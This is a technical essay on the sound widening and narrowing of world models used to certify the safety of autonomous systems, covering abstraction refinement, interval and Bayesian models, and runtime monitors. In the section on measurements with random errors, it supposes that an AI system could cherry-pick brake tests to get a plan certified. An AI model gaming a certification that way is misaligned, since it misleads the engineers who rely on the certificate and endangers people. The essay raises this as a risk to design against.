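The two bounds take little extra computation. In *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking*, Godefroid explains that a verifier can use two ordinary checks, one that resolves every unknown pessimistically and one that resolves every unknown optimistically. The requirement is true if it passes the pessimistic check and false if it fails the optimistic one.

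This method sometimes returns "unknown" when the answer could be determined. If the model doesn't record whether the gear is extended, the method returns "unknown" even for the statement "the gear is extended or it is not", which is always true. A more thorough method considers every way of filling in the missing information, but it can take far longer.

Godefroid also gives a condition under which an update keeps every definite answer. Each may transition in the new model needs a counterpart in the old one, and each must transition in the old model needs a counterpart in the new one. The new model also has to keep every fact the old one recorded about individual states. Such an update moves the two bounds closer together, so it needs evidence for each bound. An update that moves them apart needs no evidence, but it may change some answers from "true" or "false" to "unknown".

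### Why adding detail can lose a proof

Engineers often respond to an "unknown" by splitting a group of states into smaller ones. Earlier proofs of possibility requirements do not always hold after the split, even though splitting adds detail without changing any assumption about the world.

Onderka and Ratschan show what can go wrong with the landing-gear controller, which has eight states, each with at least one next state. If the model puts all eight into one group, that group has a must transition to itself, and the verifier can prove that the controller has a possible next step.

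We can now split the group into states with the gear extended and states with the gear retracted. Some extended states lead only to other extended states, and at least one leads only to a retracted state. Neither group can be reached from every extended state, so the extended group has no must transitions. The verifier can no longer prove that the controller has a next step, although the controller hasn't changed.

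The answer is now "unknown", not "false", so the new model is still sound. But it has lost a trivial proof, and it can lose useful ones the same way. The may transitions don't have this problem, because splitting groups only makes their bound more precise.

One early remedy was to keep the old groups in the model alongside the new ones. Shoham and Grumberg object that the verifier then can't combine what the model records about the old groups with what it records about the new ones. They instead use hyper-transitions, which lead from one group to a set of groups. In a must hyper-transition, every real state in the first group can reach a state in at least one group in the set. The split landing-gear model has a must hyper-transition from "extended" to the set of both groups, so the verifier can again prove that a next step exists.

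The number of hyper-transitions can grow exponentially with the number of groups, although Shoham and Grumberg describe ways to avoid this in many cases. Their later paper, *3-Valued Abstraction* (2006), showed that the models then in use, including those with hyper-transitions, still don't capture all the information that a given choice of groups allows.

Onderka and Ratschan avoid must transitions by splitting the controller's inputs instead of its states, and prove that their method never loses a definite answer. In the landing-gear example, one well-chosen input split exposes the fault, whereas splitting states takes several splits. Exposing it would take longer with a poorly chosen input.

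Engineers whose library uses one of the older methods don't have to discard a proof that has become "unknown". If they only split groups and have found no error in the old model, that model is still sound and so is the proof based on it. They can keep both until someone finds a proof in the more detailed model. If the update also corrected a mistake, they have to check whether the old proof relied on the mistake.

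## World models that use probabilities

Many world models give each outcome a probability, and the safety specification then limits the probability of an accident instead of forbidding accidents. Spreading such a model's probabilities over a larger range of outcomes can let a dangerous plan pass, even though it looks like a cautious way to widen the model.

### Why a more spread-out distribution is not wider

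Suppose a vehicle will drive through position 0 and will hit an obstacle if the obstacle lies within 1 m of that position. The world model describes the obstacle's position by a normal distribution centred on 0. With a standard deviation of 1 m, the risk of a collision is about 68%. A colleague decides that the position is less certain and raises the standard deviation to 3 m, which lowers the computed risk to about 26%. At 10 m, it would be about 8%. If the specification allows a risk of up to 30%, a plan that failed under the original model is now certified because the colleague was less sure where the obstacle is.

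Both distributions allow every position on the line, so the two models allow the same set of positions. Probabilities add up to 1, so the update can only add probability to distant positions by taking it from nearby ones. The effect on the risk depends on where the danger is. If the model places the obstacle around 3 m instead of 0, raising the standard deviation from 1 m to 3 m increases the risk from 2% to 16%, but raising it to 10 m reduces the risk to 8%.

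Satellite operators have this problem when they compute the probability that two satellites will collide. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that when the uncertainty about the distance between the satellites is ten times their combined size, the calculation always gives at least a 99.5% probability of a miss, whatever the tracking data. One NASA team treats an encounter as high risk if the computed probability of collision exceeds about 1 in 2,300. Uncertainties of hundreds of metres are normal, but for two objects with a combined radius of 5 m, the computed probability cannot reach that threshold until the uncertainty drops below 170 m, even if they are heading straight for each other.

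A larger spread sometimes does make a collision less likely. Balch and colleagues give the example of two satellites that are certain to collide unless one changes course, which it can only do by firing a badly controlled thruster in a random direction. Firing harder makes a collision less likely because the satellite's actual path varies more. Recomputing the path from worse data also increases the spread, but it doesn't change where the satellite goes, so the collision is just as likely as before.

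They conclude that it is not generally safe to compute probabilities for events that are not random. A Bayesian could reply that 0.5% may be a fair average over all such encounters, most of which are misses. That is true if the prior assumptions are good, but it doesn't help the operator of a satellite that is about to be hit. The researchers propose drawing a region around each estimated position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen confidence, and moving a satellite if the regions overlap. Worse data then make the regions larger, which makes a warning more likely.

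### Sets of distributions

Engineers can express the same kind of doubt in a world model by including several distributions. Let *Q* be the set of distributions over histories that the model allows under the plan, and let *q*(unsafe) be the probability that a distribution *q* gives to unacceptable histories. The worst-case risk is

risk(*Q*) = the largest value of *q*(unsafe) for any *q* in *Q*

Let risk(*Q*) be the largest risk under any distribution in *Q*, or the least upper bound if there is no largest value. Adding distributions to *Q* cannot lower this number, because the old ones remain. If the real distribution is in *Q*, the real risk is at most risk(*Q*). The argument from the basic case therefore still applies, with distributions in place of histories, and the condition *R* ⊆ *M* becomes the condition that *Q* contains the real distribution.

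The colleague's update replaced one distribution with another. This neither widened nor narrowed the model, because neither set of allowed distributions contains the other. To widen the model, the colleague would have had to keep the standard deviation of 1 m and add the larger ones. With every value from 1 m to 3 m in the set, the worst-case risk is still 68%. Adding values down to 0.5 m, in case the obstacle's position is more certain than assumed, raises the worst-case risk to 95%.

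The world models of Dalrymple and colleagues are of this kind. A model without probabilities also fits if we treat it as the set of all distributions over the outcomes it allows. If any of those outcomes is unsafe, one distribution in the set gives it a probability of 1, so the worst-case risk is 100%. A certificate in the basic case therefore has to rule out every unsafe behaviour.

### Interval Markov decision processes

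A Markov decision process is a model with a list of states and a list of actions. Each possible next state has a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. In an interval Markov decision process, each of these probabilities may lie anywhere in a given interval, as long as the probabilities for each action add up to 1. An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case in which every interval is a single point, as *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) notes.

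The verifier treats the model as a game in which the plan chooses an action and an adversary then chooses the worst probabilities that the intervals allow. In the usual version, the adversary may choose differently each time, even in the same state. The verifier can solve the game by working backwards from the last step. The previous section's rule about actions still applies, so an update can safely widen the intervals without evidence, but it needs evidence to safely add actions.

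Suppose a vehicle either stays safe or crashes at each step, with a crash probability in [0.001, 0.01] and so a probability of staying safe in [0.99, 0.999]. The adversary always picks a crash probability of 0.01, so the worst-case risk over ten steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The table shows the effect of changing the intervals when the specification allows a risk of 10%.

| Crash interval | Safe interval | Worst-case risk over ten steps | Certified? |
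|---|---|---|---|
| [0.001, 0.01], the original | [0.99, 0.999] | 9.6% | yes |
| [0.001, 0.02], wider | [0.98, 0.999] | 18.3% | no |
| [0.001, 0.005], narrower | [0.995, 0.999] | 4.9% | yes |
| [0.005, 0.01], narrower | [0.99, 0.995] | 9.6% | yes |

The last row has the same risk as the first because the adversary never uses the low crash probabilities that the update removed.

Because probabilities must add up to 1, an engineer has to change both intervals to widen this model, whereas changing either one is enough to narrow it. If the engineer raises the upper limit for a crash to 0.02 but leaves the safe interval at [0.99, 0.999], the risk stays at 9.6%, because a crash probability above 0.01 would push the safe probability below 0.99. Careless narrowing can leave the model with no valid probabilities. For example, if a crash has a probability of at most 0.005 and staying safe has a probability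 of at most 0.99, no pair of values adds up to 1. The standard definition excludes such models, and a library's software should check for them.

### Learning the intervals from data

Engineers need intervals that contain the real probabilities. If a vehicle completes 299 independent test steps without a crash, they can be 95% confident that the crash probability is at most 0.01 per step, because a vehicle with a higher probability would get through 299 steps less than 5% of the time. This is a case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works for any number of tests and crashes. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses it to model how often a vision system gives each possible estimate of its situation, because many other confidence intervals rely on approximations that need a large sample.

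*Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) builds whole models from such intervals. The method divides the system's continuous range of states into cells, and each cell becomes one state of the model. An action steers the system into a target area, and random noise then pushes it off course. Since the system may be anywhere in the target area before the noise acts, the method shifts the whole area by each recorded noise value. If the shifted area lies entirely inside a cell, the system certainly ends up in that cell. If the area only overlaps the cell, the system may end up there. The count of certain cases gives the lower end of the interval and the count of possible cases the upper end, each with a Clopper–Pearson margin for the limited number of samples.

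All the intervals have to be right at once. If each of *T* intervals is wrong with probability at most *β*, they are all right with probability at least 1 − *Tβ*. In the car-parking example, *T* is 452,574, so for an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have a probability of being wrong of only about one in nine million. The intervals are therefore wide unless there is a lot of data. With 1,000 noise samples, the method could guarantee only a 1.6% probability that the car reaches its goal without entering an unsafe area, compared with 57.2% with 10,000 samples.

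The 57.2% is a lower bound on the probability that the car succeeds, and the 95% is the confidence that this bound is valid. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) explains that there is a small chance that the engineers drew an unlucky dataset, which would make the guarantee invalid. This version of the method also needs less information than the earlier one, which has to sample the noise separately from the rest of the system. That is often unrealistic, so this version uses ordinary noisy observations of what the system did. It still needs a known limit on how quickly the system's response changes with the state or input. The theorem by Huang and colleagues, discussed earlier, shows that guarantees away from the data need some assumption of this kind.

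The 95% applies to all plans together, because it is the probability that the model contains the real system. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner can therefore search for the best plan using the same data that produced the intervals. If testers instead tried a thousand plans and kept the one with the best record, part of that record would be luck.

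When there are no data for an action in some state, the standard method gives every next state the interval [0, 1]. This is safe, but a plan that passes through that state may get no useful guarantee. Intervals can also be wider than the data require, because they ignore connections between probabilities. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) finds that intervals often give overly conservative results because they include behaviours that the original system does not have. It adds constraints to remove some of these behaviours.

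*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses known connections between probabilities to narrow the model. In its example, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels, and the chance of success at each position is a known combination of the two channels' reliabilities. Suppose data from elsewhere put one reliability between 0.8 and 0.9 and the other between 0.6 and 0.7. At a position where the chance of success is the average of the two, it must lie between 0.7 and 0.8, even if the rover has never been there. Solving the resulting model exactly is very hard in general, so the paper replaces it with simpler, wider models. The guarantee still holds because these models contain the original.

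The 2026 method by Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues assumes that noise is independent across coordinates, so it can learn intervals for one coordinate at a time. With ten cells along each of four axes, a standard model needs 200 million interval limits per action, while theirs needs 800,000. Because there are fewer intervals to learn, each can also be tighter, and the guaranteed probability of success rose by up to 25 percentage points in their experiments.

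These narrowings are sound only if the assumptions behind them hold. Suppose a robot drifts too far north with probability 0.1 and too far east with probability 0.1. If the two are independent, both happen with probability 0.01. If the same gust of wind causes both, the probability is 0.1, and a model that assumes independence excludes the real distribution however much data the engineers collect.

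### Bayesian updates

A Bayesian model contains several theories and gives each a weight. When new data arrive, the update multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of those data under that theory, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It adds no theories, and removes one only if the data were impossible under it. A Bayesian update is therefore neither widening nor narrowing, and the average risk across the theories may rise or fall.

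Suppose one theory gives the vehicle a crash probability of 0.001 per step, another gives 0.01, and both have equal weight. The risks over ten steps are 1.0% and 9.6%, so the average is 5.3%. After 100 steps without a crash, the weight of the 0.01 theory drops from 50% to 29%, and the average risk over the next ten steps drops to 3.5%. The model should update this way if one of the two theories is true and the initial weights were sensible.

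Suppose the true crash probability is 0.003, which neither theory allows. The true risk over ten steps is then 3.0%. In 5,000 steps we would expect about 15 crashes, which fits 0.001 much better than 0.01. The weight of the 0.01 theory falls to about one in 39,000, and the average risk falls to 1.0%. The computed risk was above the true risk before the update and is now only a third of it. More data of the same kind will not correct this error. The interval [0.001, 0.01] does not have this problem, because it contains 0.003.

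*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies when a Bayesian system can put a reliable upper limit on the risk of an action. The system considers several theories and assumes that one is correct, but doesn't know which. A majority of incorrect theories could outweigh the correct one, so it is safer to rely on the theory that predicts the most harm. To limit the influence of implausible theories, the method multiplies each theory's weight (how probable the system considers it) by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product.

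They prove that after enough independent observations from the same source, the true risk is no higher than this prediction. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and it requires the true theory to have some weight from the start. If it has none, the weight concentrates on the theories statistically closest to the truth, which may not be cautious. In the example with a true crash probability of 0.003, the committee rule also ends up with a risk estimate of 1.0%.

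Adding a missing theory is a good repair, but it can change the average risk in a misleading way. If someone adds a third theory with a crash probability of 0.0001 and gives all three equal weight, the average risk falls from 5.3% to 3.6% without any new data. The worst-case risk stays at 9.6%. A library that accepts Bayesian models could therefore certify plans against the worst case among all theories above some minimum weight. An update that lowers a theory's weight below that minimum would then narrow the model, and reviewers could ask whether the data justify it.

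### Models that may be wrong at any step

The bound (1 − *ε*)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, mentioned earlier, covers a plan proved safe for *n* steps in a model that is wrong with probability at most *ε* per step. It holds because the proof applies to what actually happens if the model is right at every step. The probability of this is

P(right at step 1) × P(right at step 2, given right at step 1) × …

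and each of the *n* factors is at least 1 − *ε*.

The calculation therefore requires *ε* to bound the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. Independent errors meet this condition, but an overall error rate of *ε* may not. Take *n* = 100 and *ε* = 0.01, for which the formula gives a 37% chance of a run without errors. Suppose that every run contains exactly one error, equally likely at any of the 100 steps. The model then has a 1% chance of being wrong at each step, yet no run is free of errors. Without this condition, engineers can rely only on the weaker bound 1 − *nε*, which is zero in this case.

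The value of *ε* must also hold for the plan being checked. Engineers who estimate it from ordinary driving may get a figure that is much too low for a plan found by an automatic search. The search looks for plans that pass in the model, and some may pass because they lead to situations where the model is wrong.

For a robot that takes one step per second over an eight-hour day, *n* is 28,800. If *ε* is one in a million, a plan proved safe for the day has at least a 97.2% chance of being safe in reality. If someone narrows the model and *ε* rises to one in 100,000, the bound drops to 75%. The real probability may be higher, since not every model error leads to an accident. To be 95% confident that *ε* is at most one in a million, the engineers would need about three million independent test steps without an error, or about 104 eight-hour days of testing.

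## What evidence makes narrowing acceptable

Engineers can widen a world model without evidence, but a model they only ever widen eventually becomes useless. If they lower the minimum *b* by 1 m/s² after every scare about the brakes, the longest stop grows from 12.5 m to 16.7 m, then 25 m, then 50 m. A car that has to leave 50 m in front of every obstacle at 36 km/h can't drive in a town. At some point the engineers will want to exclude some behaviours again, and they need a reason to think those behaviours can't happen.

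### When the real system is a text

Software verifiers remove behaviours from their models all the time, and they do it soundly. The standard method comes from Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. A program may have too many states to check one by one, so the verifier works with a smaller model:

1. It groups together states that the conditions in the program cannot tell apart. One group leads to another if any state in the first leads to any state in the second, so the model is an over-approximation of the program.
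2. It checks the property on this model. If the property holds there, it also holds for the program.
3. If the property fails, the verifier has a counterexample, a behaviour of the model that violates the property. It tests whether the program can follow the same path. If so, it has found a real bug and reports it.
4. If the program can't follow the path, the counterexample is spurious. The verifier splits a group so that the path disappears, then returns to step 2.

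A small example is a traffic light that goes from green to yellow to red. The first model merges green and yellow into a single state called "go". Since green leads to yellow, "go" leads to itself, so the model allows the light to stay on "go" forever. The real light can't, so the verifier splits "go" into green and yellow and then proves that the light always turns red again.

Clarke and colleagues also tried the method on a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines, which the existing tools they tried could not verify. After three rounds of splitting, the method found a subtle error. Verifiers still work this way, and *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes a version that starts with almost no information about the program's state and adds facts only to rule out spurious counterexamples. Ruling out one may leave others of different lengths, which take further rounds.

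Every removal here is safe because the verifier keeps every step the program can take when it splits a group. It can compute those steps exactly because it has access to the program.

A road has no program text against which engineers can check a counterexample. When the verifier rejects the 12 m plan, its counterexample is a car that brakes at 4 m/s². This is spurious because the braking rate *b* never falls below 4.5 m/s², but the engineers don't know that. They could confirm the counterexample with one reading of 4 m/s², but couldn't rule it out with a hundred readings above 4.5 m/s², since the next might be lower.

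A physical argument can help justify narrowing. If the tyres have a friction coefficient of at least 0.43 on every road the car will use, and the brakes are strong enough to use that friction, then *b* is at least 0.43 × 9.81, or about 4.2 m/s², and the 12 m plan passes. This argument still depends on measuring the friction and keeping the car off other roads.

The engineers can still use the counterexample to decide what to measure. The 12 m plan fails only for values below about 4.17, so they can ignore the rest of the range and look for evidence about those values. They can't rule those values out just because the plan fails for them, which is how assumption mining treats inconvenient moves by the environment.

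### Several candidate models at once

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) gives a method that uses observations to rule out possibilities the model had allowed. It is meant for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and so needs protection from the actions it tries.

At design time, engineers build a finite set of candidate models. Each consists of equations for the environment, a controller, a safety property and a machine-checked proof that the controller maintains the property if the equations are right. The ModelPlex method turns each candidate into two quick tests. One checks whether the candidate's controller permits a given action in the current state. The other checks whether the candidate's equations allow the latest change of state.

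While the system runs, it repeats four steps:

1. It observes the new state and drops every candidate whose equations do not allow what just happened.
2. It lists the actions that all the remaining candidates permit.
3. The learning algorithm chooses an action from this list.
4. The system carries out the action.

Together, the candidates work as one wide model, because an action has to be safe in all of them. Dropping a candidate narrows that model and usually lengthens the list of safe actions.

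The safety theorem states that the system never enters an unsafe state if one of the original candidates is accurate. A candidate is accurate if the environment always responds to its permitted actions in a way its equations allow. The argument is short. Observations never contradict the accurate candidate, so it stays in the set. Every action the system takes is therefore one that the accurate candidate permits, and that candidate's proof covers the system. The other candidates can be as wrong as you like. At worst they forbid useful actions until an observation eliminates them. (If they disagree so much that no action is safe in all of them, the method has nothing to offer, and Fulton and Platzer assume that this doesn't happen.)

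The safety guarantee depends on the set containing an accurate candidate at the start. Suppose the engineers have a dry-road candidate with *b* in [6, 8] and a wet-road candidate with *b* in [4, 6]. A reading of 7 eliminates the wet-road candidate, and the 10 m plan becomes available. If the car then drives onto a wet stretch, it will crash. The theorem still holds, because both candidates assumed that the road stays the same, so neither was accurate for the whole journey. An accurate candidate would have let the surface change along the way. A reading of 7 would not have eliminated that candidate, so the 10 m plan would not have passed.

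If the premise fails badly enough, observations will eliminate every candidate. In the published algorithm, an action is available if all remaining candidates permit it. With no candidates left, every action meets this condition, so the algorithm no longer restricts any action, even though observations have shown that all its models are wrong. The algorithm needs a check for this case and a fallback.

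Fulton and Platzer also describe an active version that favors actions whose results will distinguish between candidate models. If every state has a safe action that would show a given candidate to be wrong, the probability that this candidate survives tends to zero. A car could test its candidates by braking hard briefly while the obstacle is still far away.

Their main experiment simulates adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car ahead. The acceleration the controller requests is multiplied by an unknown random factor, which stays the same throughout an episode of up to 100 steps. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method committed no safety violations and had 204 fewer crashes than Justified Speculative Control, an earlier method by the same researchers that starts from a single model. It also earned a much higher reward. When reality departs from its model,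 the older method tries to return to what the model predicted. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) says that this seems to work when the errors are small and intermittent, but that it isn't especially principled.

The result is good evidence that the method works as the theorem guarantees, and that it needn't make the car overly cautious. It doesn't test the premise that an accurate model is among the candidates, because one was included by design.

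A second experiment shows how easily the premise could fail. A simulated car passes through an intersection and then has to avoid a pedestrian, who either stays on the pavement or enters the road somewhere within the crosswalk. Neither case covers a pedestrian who crosses elsewhere, like the woman in Tempe. However, the car sensibly restores the full set of candidates between tasks, so what it ruled out at the intersection doesn't carry over to the crosswalk.

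### What a verification-preserving update preserves

To produce the candidates, Fulton and Platzer provide a small library of "verification-preserving model updates", each of which changes a model and its proof together. Some widen the model and some narrow it:

| Update | What it does | Direction | Support it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a disturbance | Adds noise to the equations of motion | Widens | None |
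| Make an obstacle move | Has a stationary obstacle move in a circle | Widens, if the old model stays in the set | None |
| Fill in a parameter | Replaces an unknown constant with a value | Narrows | A measurement |
| Replace a worst-case bound | Uses a closer bound, obtained from a series expansion | Narrows | A proof that the new bound is still a bound |
| Learn linear dynamics | Searches for equations that fit recorded data, with no earlier model | Narrows, compared with assuming nothing | Data |

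Of the three narrowing updates, only the worst-case update can be justified by mathematics alone. It resembles splitting a group in software, because the tighter bound follows from other parts of the model that the engineers have already accepted. The other two updates need data, which a proof cannot replace.

The name "verification-preserving" could mislead a library's users, because the definition doesn't require the updated model to match the world. It only requires that the update take a formula with a proof and return a new formula with a new proof. In one of Fulton and Platzer's examples, a car's proof relies on the distance to the obstacle being greater than *v*²/(2*B*), where *v* is the car's speed and *B* is its maximum braking. Software sets the parameter by replacing *B* with a number throughout the model and the proof, and the new proof is valid whether or not the number is correct.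 With *B* = 6, the proof holds for a car that brakes 10 m before the obstacle, but on the wet road that car crashes.

Fulton and Platzer stress that safety guarantees always concern a model, and that engineers must therefore be able to understand the models that software produces. Their method also has a safeguard that the updates alone lack. If the engineers add each updated model to the set and keep the original, the set as a whole only widens at design time and narrows only after observations. A library that replaces the old model with the updated one loses this protection.

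### Narrowing a range by measurement

A finite list of candidates is awkward for a quantity such as *b*, which can take any value in a range. Control engineers instead use set-membership updating, which *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation* (2022) traces to work by Milanese and Vicino in 1991. The engineers keep a range of possible values and, after each measurement, remove the values that contradict it.

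Suppose the range for *b* is [4, 8] and a brake test gives 6.2 m/s², with an error of at most 0.5, so *b* must be in [5.7, 6.7]. This interval lies inside the old range and becomes the new one. The longest stopping distance is now 50/5.7, or 8.8 m, so the 10 m plan passes.

If the old range contained the true value and the measurement error is at most 0.5, then the new range also contains the true value. This holds after any number of measurements, provided that the value never changes. The measurements therefore justify narrowing the range as long as these assumptions are true.

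Set-membership updating is for a quantity with a single unknown value, so a reading can narrow its range. This is compatible with the rules of Lützow and colleagues, under which more data about the same brakes could widen the set of disturbances but never narrow it. Disturbances vary from one moment to the next, and a small one now doesn't rule out a large one later. If *b* could take any value in [4, 8] at each stop, the engineers would learn about one past stop from the reading of 6.2, and nothing about the next.

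Most real quantities are somewhere in between, because they change, but not arbitrarily fast. Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2017), in *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems*, handle this by assuming a limit on the rate of change. Every measurement then becomes less informative as it ages, and the values it allows spread out by the greatest possible drift. Gao, Danielson and colleagues (2025), in *Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC*, put the whole rule in one line, which in words is

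new range = (old range ∩ what the measurement allows), enlarged by the possible drift, ∩ original range.

The last term keeps the range from growing past what the engineers initially believed possible. Gao and colleagues use the rule for a robot arm that frees a jammed solar panel on a space station. The hinge's stiffness and friction are unknown, as is the exact point where the arm has gripped the panel, and too much force would break something. The arm starts with cautious ranges for all three and narrows them as the panel responds.

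For the brakes, suppose that *b* can drift by at most 0.3 m/s² per hour. Without new measurements, the range after the test grows like this:

| Time since the test | Range for *b* (m/s²) | Longest stop | Certified plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | [5.7, 6.7] | 8.8 m | 10 m, 12 m, 13 m |
| 2 hours | [5.1, 7.3] | 9.8 m | 10 m, 12 m, 13 m |
| 3 hours | [4.8, 7.6] | 10.4 m | 12 m, 13 m |
| 6 hours | [4, 8] | 12.5 m | 13 m |

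The 10 m plan needs *b* to be at least 5, so it stops passing after 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 hours. The 12 m plan lasts about 5.1 hours. After that, neither plan passes and the car needs another brake test.

A certificate based on a measurement therefore has an expiry time, and a library should store it with the certificate. The verifier has to use the range that applies when the car will brake. If it checks the 10 m plan two hours after the test for a journey an hour later, it has to use the three-hour range and reject the plan. Tanaskovic and colleagues' controller accounts for this by allowing for drift over the whole period it plans for.

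The method also saves memory by keeping only a fixed number of recent measurements. This is safe because dropping a measurement can only widen the range, and little precision is lost because the ranges implied by old measurements have grown so wide that they exclude almost nothing.

The weak point is the drift limit. A limit of 0.3 per hour is more than enough to cover brake pad wear, but a car can go from a dry road to a wet one in a second. *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* (Bujarbaruah, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) likewise assumes that the designer knows the maximum rate of change. Tanaskovic and colleagues argue that such limits are reasonable in practice, because adaptive control works only if the system changes more slowly than it responds. That may be right for heating a building, which they mention, but for a car, whether the limit holds depends on the route and the weather.

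A new test can sometimes show that an assumed limit has been broken. Suppose that an hour after the first test, when the range is [5.4, 7.0], it rains and a second test gives 4.6 ± 0.5. This allows [4.1, 5.1], which doesn't overlap with [5.4, 7.0]. Tanaskovic and colleagues point out that an empty range means the data have refuted the assumptions, and suggest restarting from the original range. This is much better than continuing with an empty model, because every plan passes under an empty model.

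But a smaller jump can go unnoticed. Suppose the true value falls to 4.9 and the second test gives 5.3 ± 0.5, which allows [4.8, 5.8]. The overlap with [5.4, 7.0] is [5.4, 5.8]. This range excludes the true value but looks precise, and the 10 m plan passes comfortably even though the car needs 10.2 m to stop. The engineers would have done better to use the second test alone. A range may become very narrow because the measurements are excellent or because they nearly contradict each other, and a reviewer should find out which.

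How narrow the range can get depends on the measurements. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) describes a result that the range closes in on the true value of a constant if the engineers know a tight limit on the disturbances and the inputs vary enough to be informative. The paper extends this result to simplified ranges that are easier to compute. If a car never brakes hard, for example, engineers can learn little about its brakes from its data. Some precision is lost if the engineers set the disturbance limit too high, but the range can exclude the true value if they set it too low.

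### Measurements with random errors

Many sensors have no strict error limit, only a typical error and a small chance of a much larger one. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu, Platzer and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to such sensors. Engineers write a single proof that uses symbols for the limits on the unknown quantities. The proof covers every value of those limits, so the system can tighten them while it runs without a new proof.

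In one example, a train must stop before a certain point on the track. Its acceleration is *θu* + *φ*, where *u* is the acceleration that the driver requests and *θ* and *φ* are unknown constants. The train begins with cautious limits on both constants, so it brakes early. As it measures its acceleration, the limits tighten, so it can brake later.

When errors are random, each tightening has some chance of excluding the true value. The engineers therefore cap the total probability of such mistakes, perhaps at one in a million, and each tightening uses up part of it. Once the cap is reached, the limits stay fixed. Feng and colleagues prove that the train then remains safe for the whole run with a probability of at least one minus the cap.

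The theorem needs two rules about the use of data. The part of the system that decides which measurements to combine must not see their values, because it could otherwise measure the same thing many times and keep only the most favourable result. The system may also use each measurement in only one control cycle, because where the train goes next depends partly on what it has measured, so reusing old measurements would also introduce this bias. A library that accepts narrowings from AI systems needs similar rules, because an AI system that has to get a plan certified and can choose which brake tests to submit can produce an unjustifiably narrow range from genuine measurements.

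The theorem also has a premise much like Fulton and Platzer's. The environment has to be "compatible" with the model, which here means that the acceleration has the form *θu* + *φ* and the errors follow the stated distribution. The budget of one in a million doesn't include the chance that this premise is false.

In another of their examples, the unknown is the slope of the track, which varies along the route. A measurement gives information about the slope at the train's current position. The engineers assume a limit on how much the slope can change per metre, so the drift rule applies with distance in place of time, and the range of possible slopes widens in proportion to how far the train has travelled since the measurement.

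### Intervals that move when the data disagree

The limits on *θ* and *φ* can only tighten, which is right for constants but dangerous for anything that changes. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, learn probability intervals that can also move and widen. Each interval has a strength, given as a range, which is the number of earlier observations the interval is assumed to represent. If new data agree with the interval, the method uses the high strength for both ends. If they conflict, it uses the low strength for the end that the data fall beyond, so that end moves quickly.

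Suppose a model gives a skid a probability of [0.10, 0.12] with a strength of 10 to 100, and the vehicle then skids in 20 of 100 trials. If the intervals for the other outcomes are loose enough to fit the data, the new limits are

lower: (100 × 0.10 + 20) / (100 + 100) = 0.150

upper: (10 × 0.12 + 20) / (10 + 100) = 0.193.

The interval has moved up and doubled in width. (If some other outcome had occurred less often than its own interval allowed, the lower limit would have moved quickly too, and the interval could have shifted without widening.)

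Suilen and colleagues tested this on a chain of 30 states, in which one action usually moves forward and another usually sends the learner back to the start. After between 100 and 100,000 runs, they swapped the two actions' probabilities. Their method was the only one compared that found the best policy both before and after the swap. They had to cap the strength so that a long history couldn't outweigh new data, and lower caps made the method adapt faster. They left out confidence intervals like those in the last section, because those assume a fixed distribution and lose their guarantee once it changes.

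An interval that adapts well can still be unsound. In the skid example, the new interval still doesn't contain 0.20. Its upper limit is an average of the old limit and the observed rate, so if the vehicle keeps skidding in exactly 20% of trials, the limit will approach 0.20 from below but never reach it. If 20% is the true probability, the calculated worst-case risk will always be slightly too low. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) confirms that intervals learned this way are not guaranteed to include the true model, although they have done well in experiments.

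The method also needs a complete list of possible outcomes from the start. It can raise the probability of a skid, but if nobody listed skidding as an outcome, more data cannot add it. I would use these intervals mainly to detect conflicts, after which the engineers can go back to a model they trust, but I would not base a certificate on the intervals alone.

### Going back to the wider model

To return to the wide model in time, the system needs a monitor that checks the narrow model while the plan runs, and a fallback that is safe in the wide one. Mitsch describes this arrangement in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, using ModelPlex monitors for controllers that use neural networks. Mitsch also suggests comparing the safety margins during operation with those during training. If the margins shrink, conditions may have changed even though the system has not yet broken any assumption.

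The fallback has to be available when the monitor gives its warning. In the braking example, only one of the three plans, braking 13 m before the obstacle, is safe for the whole range [4, 8]. If the car is relying on the range [5.7, 6.7] and gets a worrying reading at 14 m, it can switch to that plan. If it gets the reading at 11 m, restoring the wide model is too late to help, because at *b* = 4 the car would need 12.5 m to stop and no plan is safe.

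The car can deal with most of this by testing its brakes briefly at, say, 30 m and then returning to 10 m/s. If the reading is good, it may wait until 10 m to brake. If the reading is bad or doesn't arrive, it brakes at 13 m. The engineers then only have to assume that *b* stays high enough over the last 30 m of road, not that it changes slowly for two hours. A puddle just before the obstacle would still make that assumption false, but the car could use a camera to check for puddles.

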